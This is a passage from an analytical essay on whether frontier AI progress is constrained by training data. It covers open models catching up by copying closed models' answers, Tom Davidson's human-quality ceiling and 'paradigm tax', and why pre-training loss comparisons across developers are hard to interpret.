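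Patel also argues from how quickly competitors catch up. Epoch AI reported that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Rivals can collect a closed model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but they can't get its architecture or training settings that way. Patel reasons that catching up would take longer if those hidden methods drove most progress.

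A rival can benefit from training on a model's answers whatever made the model good. If a developer invented a method that drew a hundred times more from the same text, a rival could train on the resulting model's better answers without knowing the method. Copying therefore spreads the benefits of data, compute and methods alike, so a rival's success with it is not evidence of how the leader obtained its capability.

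Methods also spread through detailed papers such as DeepSeek's and through researchers who change jobs, and researchers sometimes make the same discovery independently. A four-month lag can still leave a rival at a substantial disadvantage. Epoch AI's best guess is that compute efficiency improves tenfold a year, or about 2.2-fold in four months. Training compute grows fivefold a year, or about 1.7-fold in four months. A rival four months behind on both would have between a quarter and a third of the leader's effective compute.

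A sharper test would compare open and closed models on tasks that rivals can copy and on text that they can't. If copied data explains most of the catching up, open models should nearly match closed ones on popular tasks but lag further behind in predicting private documents. Nobody can make that comparison from the published curves. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that losses are hard to compare across developers.

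### When data has to exceed human quality

Paying experts can improve data only up to the level of the best experts, because beyond that there is nothing better to copy. In a September 2026 Forethought essay, Tom Davidson calls this rough level the human-quality ceiling. Filtering removes text far below the ceiling, and expert demonstrations add data close to it. Reconstructing complex software that people have already built is also near the ceiling, because the model has the finished product to aim for.

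Davidson thinks developers can go further by having a model think for a long time about a problem and then training it to produce the improved answer quickly. The improved model can repeat the process to reach a still better answer. Checkable problems help because setting a hard problem and verifying an answer is often easier than solving it. This method is closer to drawing more from existing text than hiring experts is, because its main input is compute.

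The essay is mainly about whether AI could speed up its own development inside a data centre by improving its software while hardware grows slowly. Davidson expects data shortages to delay that process but not stop it. In this view, a limited quantity of data matters little because researchers can run many experiments on the same data, and because better software largely means getting the same capability from less compute and data.

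Davidson also describes a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned how transformers work from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs, but hardly any such material would exist for a technique an AI had just invented. The AI could write its own, but models need many varied examples to master a concept, so a handful of papers wouldn't be enough, and producing the rest would take compute and time.

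Whether progress could still accelerate depends on how the difficulty grows. Suppose successive improvements would otherwise take 10, 8 and 6.4 months. If the lack of human examples makes every step take 1.5 times as long, they take 15, 12 and 9.6 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates. Davidson assumes roughly this pattern and would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the total time. If the multiplier instead started at 1.5 and grew by 30 percent with each step, the steps would take 15, 15.6 and 16.2 months, and progress would slow down.

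Ord's argument is one reason to worry about the less favourable pattern. As tasks get longer, each mark takes more tokens, so high-quality data might become steadily more expensive. Davidson's best evidence against this is that developers have already come close to the ceiling in many areas, plausibly without any slowdown, which would suggest that the effect is small.

Davidson is more cautious about existing text. The essay says the limited quantity and quality of text are already reducing the gains from larger pre-training runs, and that progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more good internet text. New techniques such as reinforcement learning made up for this. Davidson is also unsure how much the data efficiency of training has improved over time, or whether training from scratch will ever be as data-efficient as people are. The essay's other routes include learning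 from material in the model's input without changing its parameters, and training on synthetic data.

### What the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026 leaves open

Testing how much more capability training could draw from existing text requires keeping the text the same, which frontier developers have had no reason to do. OpenAI used training data derived from smaller models for GPT-4.5, built GPT-5.5 on two years of accumulated research, and then trained GPT-6 Astra with more compute than any other model with a known compute estimate. Compute, data and methods all improve between releases, so no one can tell from a higher score how much each contributed.

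xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on an exceptionally large scale, but Transformer reports that testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Compute alone therefore doesn't explain the differences between leading models, though better methods or better data might.

Developers' explanations also differ. Google DeepMind credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). In late November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, also called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Neither explanation covers how much text the models were trained on or how many times training repeated it.

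The fall in OpenAI's pre-training loss seems to be more direct evidence, because reinforcement learning doesn't affect it. But OpenAI measured the loss on its own unpublished code, and adding more code to the training data would lower it even if the training method stayed the same. Larsen and colleagues also warn that a developer could manipulate the measure, for example by building a very capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Pachocki adds that nobody knows how low the loss can go. A steep fall therefore doesn't show how much further it can fall.

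Researchers could settle much of this by training models with old and new recipes on the same fixed collection of text from 2023, at several compute budgets up to the size of a frontier run. They would have to exclude expert demonstrations written since then, and count the compute of any model that generated synthetic text for the new recipe. The public contests that work this way are much smaller, with entrants either training on 100 million tokens or trying to match GPT-2. If a frontier developer ran the experiment, the results would be valuable to its competitors, and it would have to use a large share of its chips to train a model it couldn't sell.
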